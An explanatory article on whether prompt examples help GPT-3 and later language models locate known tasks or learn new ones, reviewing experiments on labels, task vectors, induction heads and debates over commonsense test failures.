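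If the human translation is "The girl opened the old door" and the output is "The girl opened the door", all five words match, as do three of the four pairs, two of the three triples and one of the two four-word sequences. Multiplying these shares gives 0.25, whose fourth root is 0.71. Multiplying that by 0.82, the penalty for the missing word, gives a score of about 58 out of 100. A good translation also loses points if it uses different words from the human one. In practice the counts cover the whole set of sentences, not each one separately.

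The experiment used three prompt formats: the one from the GPT-3 paper, the colon prompt with "French:" and "English:" labels, and the description of a masterful translator. The first three rows below are scores that OpenAI had published for models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion weights. Reynolds and McDonell took these models to be Babbage and Curie.

| Prompt format | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
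|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper, as published | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-3 paper, as published | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| GPT-3 paper, as published | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| GPT-3 paper, reproduced | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3 paper, reproduced | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| GPT-3 paper, reproduced | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Colon prompt | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Colon prompt | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Colon prompt | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
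| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

Reynolds and McDonell emphasised that the colon prompt with no examples beat the reproduced prompt with ten, but it did so only on Curie and lost narrowly on Babbage. The masterful translator prompt beat the ten-example prompt on both models, though without error bars, its 1.4-point lead on Babbage may be noise.

The effect of adding examples within each format is better evidence for task location. In the GPT-3 paper's format, adding ten examples raised the score by 9.2 points on each model. In the colon format, ten examples added only 0.6 points on Babbage and 0.1 on Curie. This is roughly what the sum over tasks predicts if the labels had already made the task clear. A single example lowered the colon prompt's score by 5.5 points on Babbage and 5.7 on Curie, which is hard to explain if examples mainly teach the task.

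In many of the zero-shot failures with the GPT-3 paper's format, Curie did not attempt a translation. If its translations were as good with that format as with the colon prompt, and the rest of its output matched nothing, the drop from 33.3 to 18.7 would mean that it failed to attempt about 44% of the sentences, but nobody published a count. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that with these failures removed from the scores, prompts with no examples and prompts with 64 would come out much closer, perhaps equal, while prompts with one example would do significantly worse than either. They left this test for future work, though it would have been more direct than the one they ran.

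OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples are the highest in the table. Reynolds and McDonell stopped at ten because API limits kept them from running 64. The other 54 examples may have taught the model something, or they may have located the task more precisely, for instance by showing the style of the human translations, which BLEU rewards matching. The published scores may also be slightly higher because they came from a search for a likely completion.

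Reynolds and McDonell also wrote that most of the worst zero-shot prompts in the GPT-3 paper, especially those for question-answering tests, could easily be improved in the same way, but they gave no scores for these.

### Babbage and Curie were smaller than assumed

EleutherAI later estimated the sizes of the models in OpenAI's API by running them on four standard tests and comparing the results with those in the GPT-3 paper. Babbage, one of the API models, scored 54.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a description. In the paper, the model with 1.3 billion weights scored 54.7% and the one with 6.7 billion scored 67.4%. Babbage's scores on the other three tests were also close to the smaller model's.

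Curie is slightly harder to match to a model size. Its 68.5% on HellaSwag falls between the scores of the 6.7-billion-weight model and the 13-billion one, which scored 70.9%. But LAMBADA, the test of supplying a passage's last word, also measures perplexity, or how badly a model predicts the right word. Curie's perplexity was 4.00, the same as the 6.7-billion model's, while the 13-billion model's was 3.56. EleutherAI concluded that Babbage had about 1.3 billion weights and Curie about 6.7 billion, but warned that the evidence was suggestive rather than conclusive, partly because OpenAI had probably kept adjusting its models.

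If the estimates are right, Reynolds and McDonell compared both models with published scores for larger ones. Babbage has no counterpart among those scores. Curie belongs next to the column they had assigned to Babbage:

| Examples | Published, 6.7 billion weights | Curie, GPT-3 paper's format | Curie, colon prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 | 18.7 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 31.6 | 24.1 | 27.6 |
| 10 | not reported | 27.9 | 33.4 |
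| 64 | 36.4 | not run | not run |

The correction mostly strengthens their case. The colon prompt without examples now scores more than twice the published zero-shot figure, and it trails the 64-example result by 3.1 points instead of 5.0.

But the correction also reveals a weakness in the baseline. Curie did 3.2 points better than the published model with no examples and 7.5 points worse with one. A difference in size would not raise one score and lower the other, so something else about the setup must have differed, and OpenAI's version evidently gained much more from a single example. Beating the reproduced ten-example score of 27.9 is therefore less impressive than it looks. The colon prompt leads OpenAI's published one-example score of 31.6 by 1.7 points.

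The new sizes also make Curie about five times as large as Babbage instead of twice as large. Perhaps Babbage needed examples to recognise a task that Curie could recognise from two labels. The difference between their results could also be due to chance. In a separate test, EleutherAI gave several models different prompts for classifying the sentiment of film reviews and found that how well a prompt worked on one model had almost no correlation with how well it worked on another. Accuracy varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about eight percentage points on both Babbage and Curie, so the better of two prompts for one model can't be expected to be better for the other.

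### When examples mislead

Adding one example to the colon prompt lowered its performance, which Reynolds and McDonell blamed on what they called semantic contamination. If the example is about a minister's resignation and the next French sentence is about rain, the English translation may continue the minister's story. Fine-tuning treats training examples as separate cases, but a model processes a prompt as one text, and consecutive sentences in a text are usually about the same thing. A longer series of unrelated examples looks less like a single story, which may be why the colon prompt's performance recovered with ten examples. Other researchers had taken advantage of this effect by choosing examples similar in content to each new case.

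Examples can also lead to overfitting, where the model picks up a narrower rule than the user intended. Suppose a user wants GPT-3 to sort numbers and gives two examples: 5, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 5; and 9, 3, 4 becomes 3, 4, 9. Both examples fit "sort the list", but also "move the first number to the end". For the new list 4, 7, 2, the first rule gives 2, 4, 7 and the second gives 7, 2, 4. The prompt gives the model no reason to prefer sorting, except that sorting is more common.

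A simpler problem is that examples can distract the model. A prompt with 32 lists of ten numbers, each followed by its sorted copy, contains 640 numbers that the model has to ignore while it sorts the current list. It may copy a number from an earlier list or imitate the format of the answers without working out the order.

The last problem is contextual baggage, the expectations that come with the kind of document the examples resemble. A column of unsorted and sorted lists might be a school worksheet, which could contain pupils' mistakes. Python documentation that shows the output of a sorting function implies that a computer did the sorting, so the answer should be right.

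In a companion post to the expanded online version of Reynolds and McDonell's argument, GPT-3 sorted lists better when the prompt looked like a tutorial on Python's `list.sort()` function than when it contained a series of solved lists. In October 2021, Aivean gave Codex a prompt in a similar style in *Evaluate Codex accuracy on random list sorting task*. The prompt explains that calling the function puts the smallest integer first and the largest last.

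Only part of this result held up when someone repeated the test on davinci-002, the base model that OpenAI offered as a replacement for GPT-3. The model sorted lists of five numbers easily with any prompt. With lists of ten, it sorted about 60% correctly without examples and about 25% after 32 examples. Each figure came from 200 attempts, so the difference is too large to be chance. A plain prompt without examples did just as well as the Python one, so there was no sign that the Python setting helped. The test also can't show which of the four problems made the examples harmful. On the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, a newer model, the same person found no clear difference between the prompts.

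With a chat model, users less often need an example just to indicate the task. *SortBench* (2025), for instance, tests language models on sorting with a short instruction and no examples, on the grounds that such a basic ability shouldn't depend on a carefully designed prompt.

### Roish and the limits of locating

Some readers concluded that Reynolds and McDonell thought zero-shot prompts were always better. The expanded online version denies this and describes examples as a very powerful way to communicate with both people and models. Examples are especially useful for a task that works like a single function, because they give close control over the format of the answer. The paper had already listed cases where examples work best, such as an unusual format or a task that is easier to show than to describe.

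The expanded version illustrates this with an invented language called Roish. The prompt gives the English sentence "Writing about language models is fun." and its Roish translation, "Writingro aboutro languagero modelsro isro funro.", followed by "The weather is lovely!" for the model to translate. The answer should be "Thero weatherro isro lovelyro!"

Roish is a hard case for the task-location argument because both premises fail. One sentence conveys the whole language, at least as far as anyone has defined it. The labels "French:" and "English:" can be enough to get a translation for French, but Roish's name alone could not be, because the language was not in GPT-3's training data. Without an example, the user would have to state the rule. The example therefore gives the model information that its weights don't contain, so it teaches the model Roish in the everyday sense of the word.

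A defender of task location could answer that GPT-3's training data included plenty of word games, including ones that add the same syllable to every word. On this view, the model had already learned the general task of adding an ending, and the example only had to specify which ending. Picking one of the 676 possible two-letter endings takes 9.4 bits, far less than learning French would take. In the sum over tasks, each ending could count as a separate task with a very low starting probability, which a single example raises to nearly 1.

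If this defence counts every possible rule as a task already in the sum, then all learning from a prompt is locating, and the claim rules nothing out. The claim is definite only if the tasks are limited to ones the model had a fair chance of picking up in training, like translating French. The disagreement is then about how much of a task the model already has and how much the prompt must supply. Nearly all of what the model needed for French was in its weights, while for Roish it had the general operation and the prompt supplied the particular rule.

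A sharper test uses examples that contradict what the model learned in training, so that locating the familiar task gives the wrong answer. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested this by swapping the labels in classification examples. Small models still gave the original labels, while sufficiently large ones could give the swapped ones.

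## Later tests of whether examples can teach

Reynolds and McDonell's translation test couldn't show whether solved examples help a model recognise a task it already knows or teach it a new rule, because a correct example can do both at once. From late 2021, researchers separated these effects by giving models examples with wrong answers, meaningless labels or rules that appeared nowhere in the training data.

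### The Bayesian account

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out when the Bayesian account of task location should hold. They assumed that each training document has a hidden concept, which governs what kind of information tends to come next. In a short biography, for instance, a nationality usually follows the name, and then an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the model can use the same ability to continue with "Polish".

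Such a prompt is still an odd document, since no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues asked whether these jumps would mislead the model. After *n* examples, the odds of a wrong concept against the right one have changed by a factor of

exp(n × r), where r = (1/n) × log[P(prompt | wrong concept) / P(prompt | right concept)]

If *r* settles at a negative number, the odds of the wrong concept shrink exponentially as examples are added. At *r* = −0.5, ten examples cut those odds to 0.7% of their starting value. Xie and colleagues proved that the odds shrink this way when the evidence inside the examples outweighs the confusion from the jumps between them. The model's top answer then approaches the best possible one. Longer examples help because they contain more ordinary text for each jump. In this theory, the questions also count as evidence, so examples could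 identify a task even if their answers were poor.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated GINC, an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents drawn from five concepts, and trained small models on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens each, a 4-layer transformer reached 60.2% accuracy and a 12-layer one reached 81.2%. In one version of the data, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, but recovered with more. Curie's scores with the colon prompt had dipped and recovered in the same way.

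In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts that were not in the model's training data, as task location predicts. But training on only five concepts is unlikely to give a model a general ability to learn new ones, so the failure is weak evidence about GPT-3, which was trained on far more varied text.

Researchers also dispute whether real language models are Bayesian in this sense. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes several papers that extend the account. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence against it: language models reportedly violate the martingale property. This property requires a Bayesian learner's current forecast to equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after seeing more data, when the order of the data carries no information. The account may therefore not describe what happens inside language models.

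### Random labels

If examples only identify a task, wrong answers in them should do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using 16 classification datasets and 10 multiple-choice ones. They tested six models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million weights to the largest GPT-3, but limited resources meant they ran the two biggest on only six of the datasets. Each prompt held 16 examples. In the main test, they replaced every correct answer with a random choice from the possible answers, so a favorable film review was as likely to be labeled "negative" as "positive".

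Giving the examples random answers lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with these examples still generally scored higher than prompts with no examples.

Other parts of the examples turned out to matter more. Min and colleagues scored each model by two methods. The direct method asks how probable each label is given the text, and the channel method asks how probable the text is given each label. They then made further changes:

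| Change to the examples | Effect |
|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences in place of the usual texts | 3 to 16 points lower in most set-ups |
| Random English words in place of the possible labels | 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, little change with the channel method |
| Texts without labels, or labels without texts | About as bad as no examples, or worse |

Min and colleagues cited Reynolds and McDonell and agreed that the models' ability came from training. They disagreed that this makes examples unnecessary and considered them the easiest and least ambiguous way to indicate a task. They wrote that if "learning" means picking up the connection between inputs and answers, their results suggest that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt.

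One weakness of the main test is that random labels are often right by chance, half the time when there are two possible labels. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice tasks but lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the averages hid large differences between tasks. They ran GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B on 17 classification datasets, varied the share of correct labels, and fitted a straight line to the results:

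accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of labels that are correct)

In their own set-up, the average slope β₁ reached 0.309, which means a difference in accuracy of about 31 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. On one hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points. At the average slope, random labels in a two-way task would lower accuracy by about 15 points, several times the drop Min and colleagues had reported.

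Much of the disagreement comes from how the experiments were set up. Yoo and colleagues used the direct method for their main counterexample and found that the channel method makes a model less sensitive to wrong labels. They also found that the tasks with the lowest sensitivity were mostly ones the model could hardly do. Wrong labels can't lower accuracy much when a model is already close to guessing, so some of the apparent insensitivity to labels was failure at the task.

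Their objection doesn't rule out task recognition, however. More detailed task descriptions in the prompt made wrong labels less harmful, as expected if the description had already identified the task. Some of the damage on the hate speech data also came from changing how often each label appeared, since most of the texts there belong to one class. With balanced examples, the average slope on the lopsided datasets was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX-20B and 0.308 for GPT-J.

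### Fitting functions the model has never seen

Wrong labels can show that a model relies on what it already knows, but they are a poor test of whether it could learn something new. To test for new learning, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer from scratch on numbers instead of text. The model had GPT-2's general design but only 9.5 million weights.

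Each prompt used a different linear function, which multiplies each input number by a hidden weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are two inputs and the examples are (1, 0) → 3 and (0, 1) → −2. The hidden weights must be 3 and −2, so the answer for (2, 5) is 6 − 10 = −4. Garg and colleagues used 20 inputs, so 20 examples are enough to determine the function exactly. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data, then makes no error.

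The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero would score about 1. It could not have done this by looking up a function from training, because even the closest of the 32 million it had seen would have given an error of around 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained the model on only 10,000 functions, and it reached a similar error, though the closest match would have given about 0.5.

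Transformers trained on harder functions, including small neural networks and decision trees, got comparable results. The one trained on linear functions also still worked when the examples in the prompt contained noise that was absent from its training data. So a transformer with fixed weights can work out a new rule from a prompt.

It's less clear what this means for GPT-3, since Garg and colleagues' model, unlike GPT-3, had trained only on this exercise. Task location can also be defended here as it was for Roish, because the model had already learned one general task, fitting a line. But this time the prompt had to supply 20 arbitrary numbers instead of a two-letter ending.

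### Swapped and meaningless labels

Wei and colleagues took up the question again in large language models, using the swapped labels described earlier. They used six two-way classification tasks with 16 examples per class, swapped a growing share of the labels, and scored the answers against the original labels. A model that ignored the swap would keep its usual accuracy, while one that adopted it completely would score 0%.

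With all labels in the examples swapped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-following models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It gave the swapped answer more than three-quarters of the time. The accuracy of the GPT-3 base models never fell far below 50%, so the examples could cancel what those models had learned about the labels but not reverse it.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models are better able to override earlier learning. For GPT-3 this is slightly circular, since they classed even the version with 175 billion weights as "small" because it behaved like the small ones. OpenAI also hadn't published the size of text-davinci-002. Google's PaLM models are better evidence, because the three versions, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, had the same training data. With swapped labels, PaLM's accuracy went as low as 31%, but the versions that Google had further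 trained on instructions never did worse than guessing. That further training seems to have made the ordinary meaning of a label harder to override.

In another test, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so the models had no usual label meanings to override. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models scored at chance and the largest scored well above it.

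*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that smaller open models, including LLaMA and Falcon, also usually did significantly worse with swapped labels, at least on tasks they could already do.

### Measuring the two abilities separately

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured recognition and learning side by side. They used 16 classification datasets and gave models 8, 16 or 32 examples with three kinds of label:

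| Kind of label | Label on a favourable film review | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | Recognition and learning |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by chance | Recognition only |
| Abstract | A number, reassigned for every prompt | Learning |

The reassignment matters because numbers, too, have associations. Pan and colleagues found that models tended to connect "0" with negative reviews. For the abstract labels, the researchers also removed all wording that described the task.

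With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model, with about 350 million weights, already scored roughly 10 points above chance after eight examples. Small models given eight examples did about as well with random labels as with correct ones.

With abstract labels, by contrast, small models did poorly however many examples they got, while large ones improved steadily with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B, an open model from Meta, did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the correct words. LLaMA-65B was also improving but still did worse with the numbers. Models improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

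This fits the swapped-label results for GPT-3 better than it may seem. The largest model could learn that "1" means a favourable review because nothing in its training strongly contradicted that, whereas learning that "negative" means a favourable review requires overriding what it learned from a great deal of text.

How much the model learned is debatable. There are two ways to assign two numbers to "favourable" and "unfavourable", so the assignment carries one bit of information. For a dataset with six types of question there are 720 ways, or about 9.5 bits, nearly the same as for the Roish ending. The model still has to work out which difference between the texts the labels correspond to, but its ability to tell praise from complaint comes from training. Pan and colleagues conceded that mapping new labels onto old concepts might count as an advanced form of recognition.

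Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked two abilities through training: recognizing a known task from examples and learning a new one from them. They found that the two compete. They also combined two small models adaptively, and the pair outperformed a model more than twice as large.

### Prompts with many more examples

Later models can take in far more examples than GPT-3 could, which allows another test of task location. If examples only identify the task, their benefit should level off quickly.

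*Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that models that handle both images and text performed substantially better with many examples than with few. Gemini 1.5 Pro's performance generally rose log-linearly, with each doubling of the number of examples adding roughly the same amount. GPT-4o also improved on most datasets, but less steadily.

Steady gains over many doublings of the number of examples are hard to explain if the examples only identify the task. The examples could still be refining something the model had partly learned in training, such as how human labellers distinguish two similar categories. Outsiders can't check this for Gemini or GPT-4o because they don't know what was in the training data.

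### Inside the network

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a network that make use of examples. The best understood is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains it with the sequence A B C A B, where the model should predict C. It takes two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text:

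1. A head in an early layer adds to each position some information about the token just before it. The position of C now carries a trace of B.
2. At the second B, the induction head searches the earlier text for a position with a trace of B. It finds C and makes C more likely as the next token.

This procedure works whatever A, B and C are, even for a name that was not in the training data. The model applies a method stored in its weights to content from the prompt, which does not clearly fit either side of a strict division between locating and learning.

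In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off induction heads in models that were predicting artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then did no better than chance, and one with 3 billion got much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads form in a simplified transformer. The training time the heads needed to form grew roughly with the square of the context length.

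Other work supports something closer to recognition. When a prompt contains pairs such as "chat → cat", the model's internal state at the last arrow contains a list of numbers that summarises the task. Researchers can extract this list, which they call a task vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples, but adds that how it forms and works is still poorly understood.

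*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies four circuits in small transformers, including a "task recognition head". Early layers collect evidence from the examples, the head combines it into a task vector, and later layers use the vector to produce an answer. This looks much like the Bayesian account, except that the recognition head could also handle tasks it wasn't trained on, under much tighter conditions than an induction head. Nobody had yet found the matching circuit in a large language model.

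A model that learns a new structure from a prompt may still be unable to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt traces walks through a hidden layout, such as a line. Open-weight models formed internal representations of the layout, but these were "largely inert" when a further task required them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better, especially with lines. These models are about a year old, so the newest ones may do better still.

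### Where the 2021 claim holds

Task location is most accurate for tasks that need a lot of knowledge and have familiar answers, such as translating French or judging the tone of a review. It also describes small models and prompts of about eight examples well. In those conditions, correct labels added little over random ones on average, although Yoo and colleagues' hate speech result shows that this may not hold for a particular task.

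Reynolds and McDonell's translation test was close to these conditions. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the largest GPT-3 model was the one that clearly learned new labels. Reynolds and McDonell had not measured that model, so their results don't rule out that it could learn simple rules from a prompt, as it apparently could once it had 16 examples.

The claim fails for arbitrary rules if the model is large enough or has had suitable training. Examples can teach such a model what an unfamiliar label means, and sometimes that a familiar label now means the opposite. How much more they can teach a general language model is less certain, because nearly all of these experiments used classification. New labels are easy to test but take very little information to learn. The most demanding rules, Garg and colleagues' functions, were given to a model trained only to learn such functions.

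## Whether failures showed limits of the model or of the prompt

Experiments on prompt examples compare average scores over many questions, but public arguments about GPT-3 in 2020 were often about single answers. One person would post a foolish completion as proof that the model lacked common sense, and another would reply with a prompt that produced a sensible one.

Branwen's rule for these arguments was that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. The reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

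1. GPT-3's output depends on the prompt and the sampling settings as well as on its weights.
2. If some prompt gets right answers that luck can't explain and that the prompt doesn't give away, the model must have the ability.
3. If a prompt gets wrong answers, a different prompt might still get right ones.
4. A success can therefore show that GPT-3 has an ability, while a failure shows only that one prompt, at one setting, did not bring it out.

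The argument was common by August 2020, when two critics complained that many optimists were making it. Sabeti made nearly the same point in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*.

Branwen traced most of GPT-3's errors to four causes:

- The context window was too short to hold what the model needed.
- The prompt was poor, so the model continued some other kind of text.
- The tokens hid letters or digits that the task depended on.
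- Random sampling picked a wrong token although the model rated the right one highly.

He would consider that a language model might be unable to do the task only after ruling these out. He compared careless testers to a psychologist who gives an IQ test to a hostile child, who can easily fail on purpose but is unlikely to do well by accident. He also pointed out that about 4% of people in surveys agree that lizard people rule the earth, and nobody concludes from this that humans can't reason.

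Repeated sampling can show a little more than Branwen's rule suggests. If a prompt gets the right answer 5% of the time, the probability of 59 wrong answers in a row is just under 5%. So 59 straight failures are fair evidence that this prompt works less than 5% of the time, but they are no evidence about how well a different prompt would work.

### Nonsense questions

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (July 2020), Kevin Lacker tested how human GPT-3 seemed. He used OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt, which contained five factual questions with correct answers, and did not report his sampling settings. GPT-3 answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight. It also answered that the sun has one eye, that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. When Lacker asked whether it understood the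 questions, it answered that it did.

Every question in the prompt had a confident answer, so another confident answer was the obvious continuation. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied on Twitter that GPT-3 was trying to complete what it thought the AI in the dialogue would do, not to be right. He added an introduction in which a brilliant AI answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense questions. Sabeti was surprised that this worked. Lacker links to Cammarata's prompt in the original post and acknowledges that GPT-3's behaviour can change drastically with the prompt.

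A model that said "yo be real" to everything would also catch every nonsense question. The critic Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that a later version of the prompt separated ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense, and set out to test this with meaningful questions on obscure subjects. Another user tried the same prompt on text-davinci-002 and found that the model seemed to treat anything it couldn't answer as nonsense. That model was newer than the one Lacker used, so the result may not apply to the earlier one. GPT-3 could evidently treat strange questions differently once Cammarata's prompt allowed it, but showing that it recognised nonsense would take a mixture of absurd questions and merely odd ones.

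### Marcus and Davis's 157 tests

OpenAI did not give Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis access to GPT-3, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran their prompts in August 2020. Marcus and Davis published all 157 results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). They had most prompts run twice, once at temperature 0 and once at temperature 0.7 with top-p at 0.9 and a frequency penalty of 0.5. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

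Marcus and Davis called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had first tried their questions in AI Dungeon, which ran an altered GPT-3, and had dropped the ones it answered reasonably without keeping a record of them. GPT-3 therefore did well on 45% of the questions that the game had failed. Branwen described this as GPT-3 solving half of the failures, and argued from it that AI Dungeon was a poor substitute for the API. The screening makes the failure rate useless as an estimate of GPT-3's common sense, but the 70 failures still count because they came from GPT-3 itself.

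Some of the failures appeared in one run but not in another. Marcus and Davis's article in MIT Technology Review, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, prints six failures. In one prompt, the narrator stirs lemonade with a cigarette. At temperature 0.7, GPT-3's continuation drifted into the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, but at temperature 0 the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success. In another prompt, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. The continuation at temperature 0 was to saw the door in half, while the run at 0.7 sensibly suggested taking the table apart. In both cases the article prints the failed version, although it links to the full list.

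Four related prompts are harder to explain away. In each, someone absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of something into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and is very thirsty. The last column gives results from a rerun in 2022 with text-davinci-002:

| Added to the juice | 2020, temperature 0 | 2020, temperature 0.7 | 2022, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach | Ends up in hospital | Takes two gulps, tastes fine | Spits it out |
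| Suntan lotion | Ends up in hospital | Tastes a bit odd | No effect, unless allergic |
| Lubricant | Ends up in hospital | First sip is fine | Gags and spits it out |
| Grape juice | Dies | Brother looks alarmed | Tastes poor, probably harmless |

At temperature 0, GPT-3 wrote a worse outcome for someone who drank grape juice than for someone who drank bleach. Marcus and Davis explained that a phrase like "You are now dead" often follows this kind of build-up, whatever is in the glass. A defender of GPT-3 could accept that explanation and blame the build-up in the prompt. A story that mentions a sniff and a blocked nose is usually about poison, and Marcus and Davis had written many prompts in the second person to suit AI Dungeon, which made them look even more like scenes from a game. On either account, GPT-3 was continuing a scene rather than assessing a drink, and whether it could have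 assessed the drink with a different prompt remains in dispute.

Marcus and Davis tested whether the prompt was at fault by rewriting the grape juice question. They added an introduction saying that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, and offered two options. GPT-3 correctly chose "safe", but a guess would have been right half the time, so one answer proves little. Testing the bleach version and a few dozen other mixtures with the same introduction and options would have given stronger evidence.

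Their grading was sometimes harsh. In one prompt, a diner tried to drink soup with his eyeglasses, and GPT-3 continued the story by having him ask a neighbour to share a spoon. They marked this a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, although the situation in the prompt was also unrealistic.

### The rerun of 2022

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave six of the failed prompts to the current version of GPT-3. It got four right and one wrong, and one answer was questionable. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only failures can reveal improvement but never decline. They ran 80 of their original examples on text-davinci-002, once each, and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. In 2020 GPT-3 had correctly completed a puzzle in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, but the newer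 model answered 5 instead of 7.

The success rate rose from 45% to 50%. With samples this small, chance alone could produce that difference, so the rerun is compatible with no improvement or a fairly large one. Davis and Marcus agreed that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers and stayed on the subject. They graded strictly, failing an otherwise good answer about the soup because it suggested asking for a fork.

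Retesting a published failure with its old wording also can't show why the model now succeeds. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3 had earlier answered a question about Donald Trump's tweets by rambling about the prices of corn and krill, but later gave the same sensible reply every time, that there was no known reason for the correlation. The model may have improved in general, OpenAI may have trained it on corrections from people who had seen such failures, or the published question may have been in the model's training text. New questions of the same kind could help distinguish these explanations.

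### Letter strings and sums

Mitchell, in *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies*, used puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter devised in the early 1980s. If abc changes to abd, most people say that pqr changes to pqs. For ppqqrr the natural answer is ppqqss, which treats each pair as one unit. The string xyz is harder because no letter follows z. There is no official right answer, but people tend to agree.

Branwen attributed at least some of GPT-3's mistakes to tokenization, as he had with anagrams. He reported that it failed a simple problem of this type when the letters ran together but solved it when they were separated by spaces. The spaces add no information about the answer, so this is better evidence that GPT-3 already had the ability than the reworded grape juice question is. Branwen acknowledged that spacing did not fix every problem.

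The argument over letter strings was still going on in 2023, when *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* claimed that GPT-3 had acquired the ability to solve a broad range of analogy problems without examples. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) tested GPT-3 on variants of the letter strings, and it failed even the easiest ones. A person who understands the rule can normally apply it to an easy variant, so these failures are stronger evidence than a failure on one fixed wording. They suggest that GPT-3's successes relied on something narrower than the general rule.

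Branwen's case was stronger for arithmetic. In the GPT-3 paper, the largest model added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, but five-digit numbers only about 9% of the time. GPT-3's tokenizer splits long numbers unpredictably. For example, 70710 may be a single token or be split in any of several ways. Commas break a number into groups of at most three digits, which makes the tokens more consistent. Matt Brockman tested thousands of sums and found that adding commas improved accuracy several-fold and that dollar signs helped a little more.

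Adding commas to the numbers doesn't reveal the answer, so GPT-3 must have been able to do more arithmetic than the plain format suggested. It is less clear why commas help. They simplify the tokens, but they may also be more common in documents where someone has checked the figures. The tokens don't account for all the errors, either. When Lacker asked what number comes before 10,000, written with the comma, GPT-3 answered "Nine thousand and ninety-nine". For the number before a million, it gave nine hundred thousand and ninety-nine. It seems to have learned that such answers end in "ninety-nine" without working out the rest.

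### Parity

The parity task asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so a model can't get by on a rough impression of the string. *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task* puts the question with seven examples. (The instruction asks for a 1 when the count is even, but the examples all use 1 for odd, so a prompt containing both would contradict itself.)

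Branwen tried it and reported that GPT-3 failed. He separated the digits with spaces to avoid the token problem, but GPT-3 mostly copied the previous line. He also checked the log-probabilities and found that GPT-3 gave 0 and 1 almost equal probability, however many examples he added.

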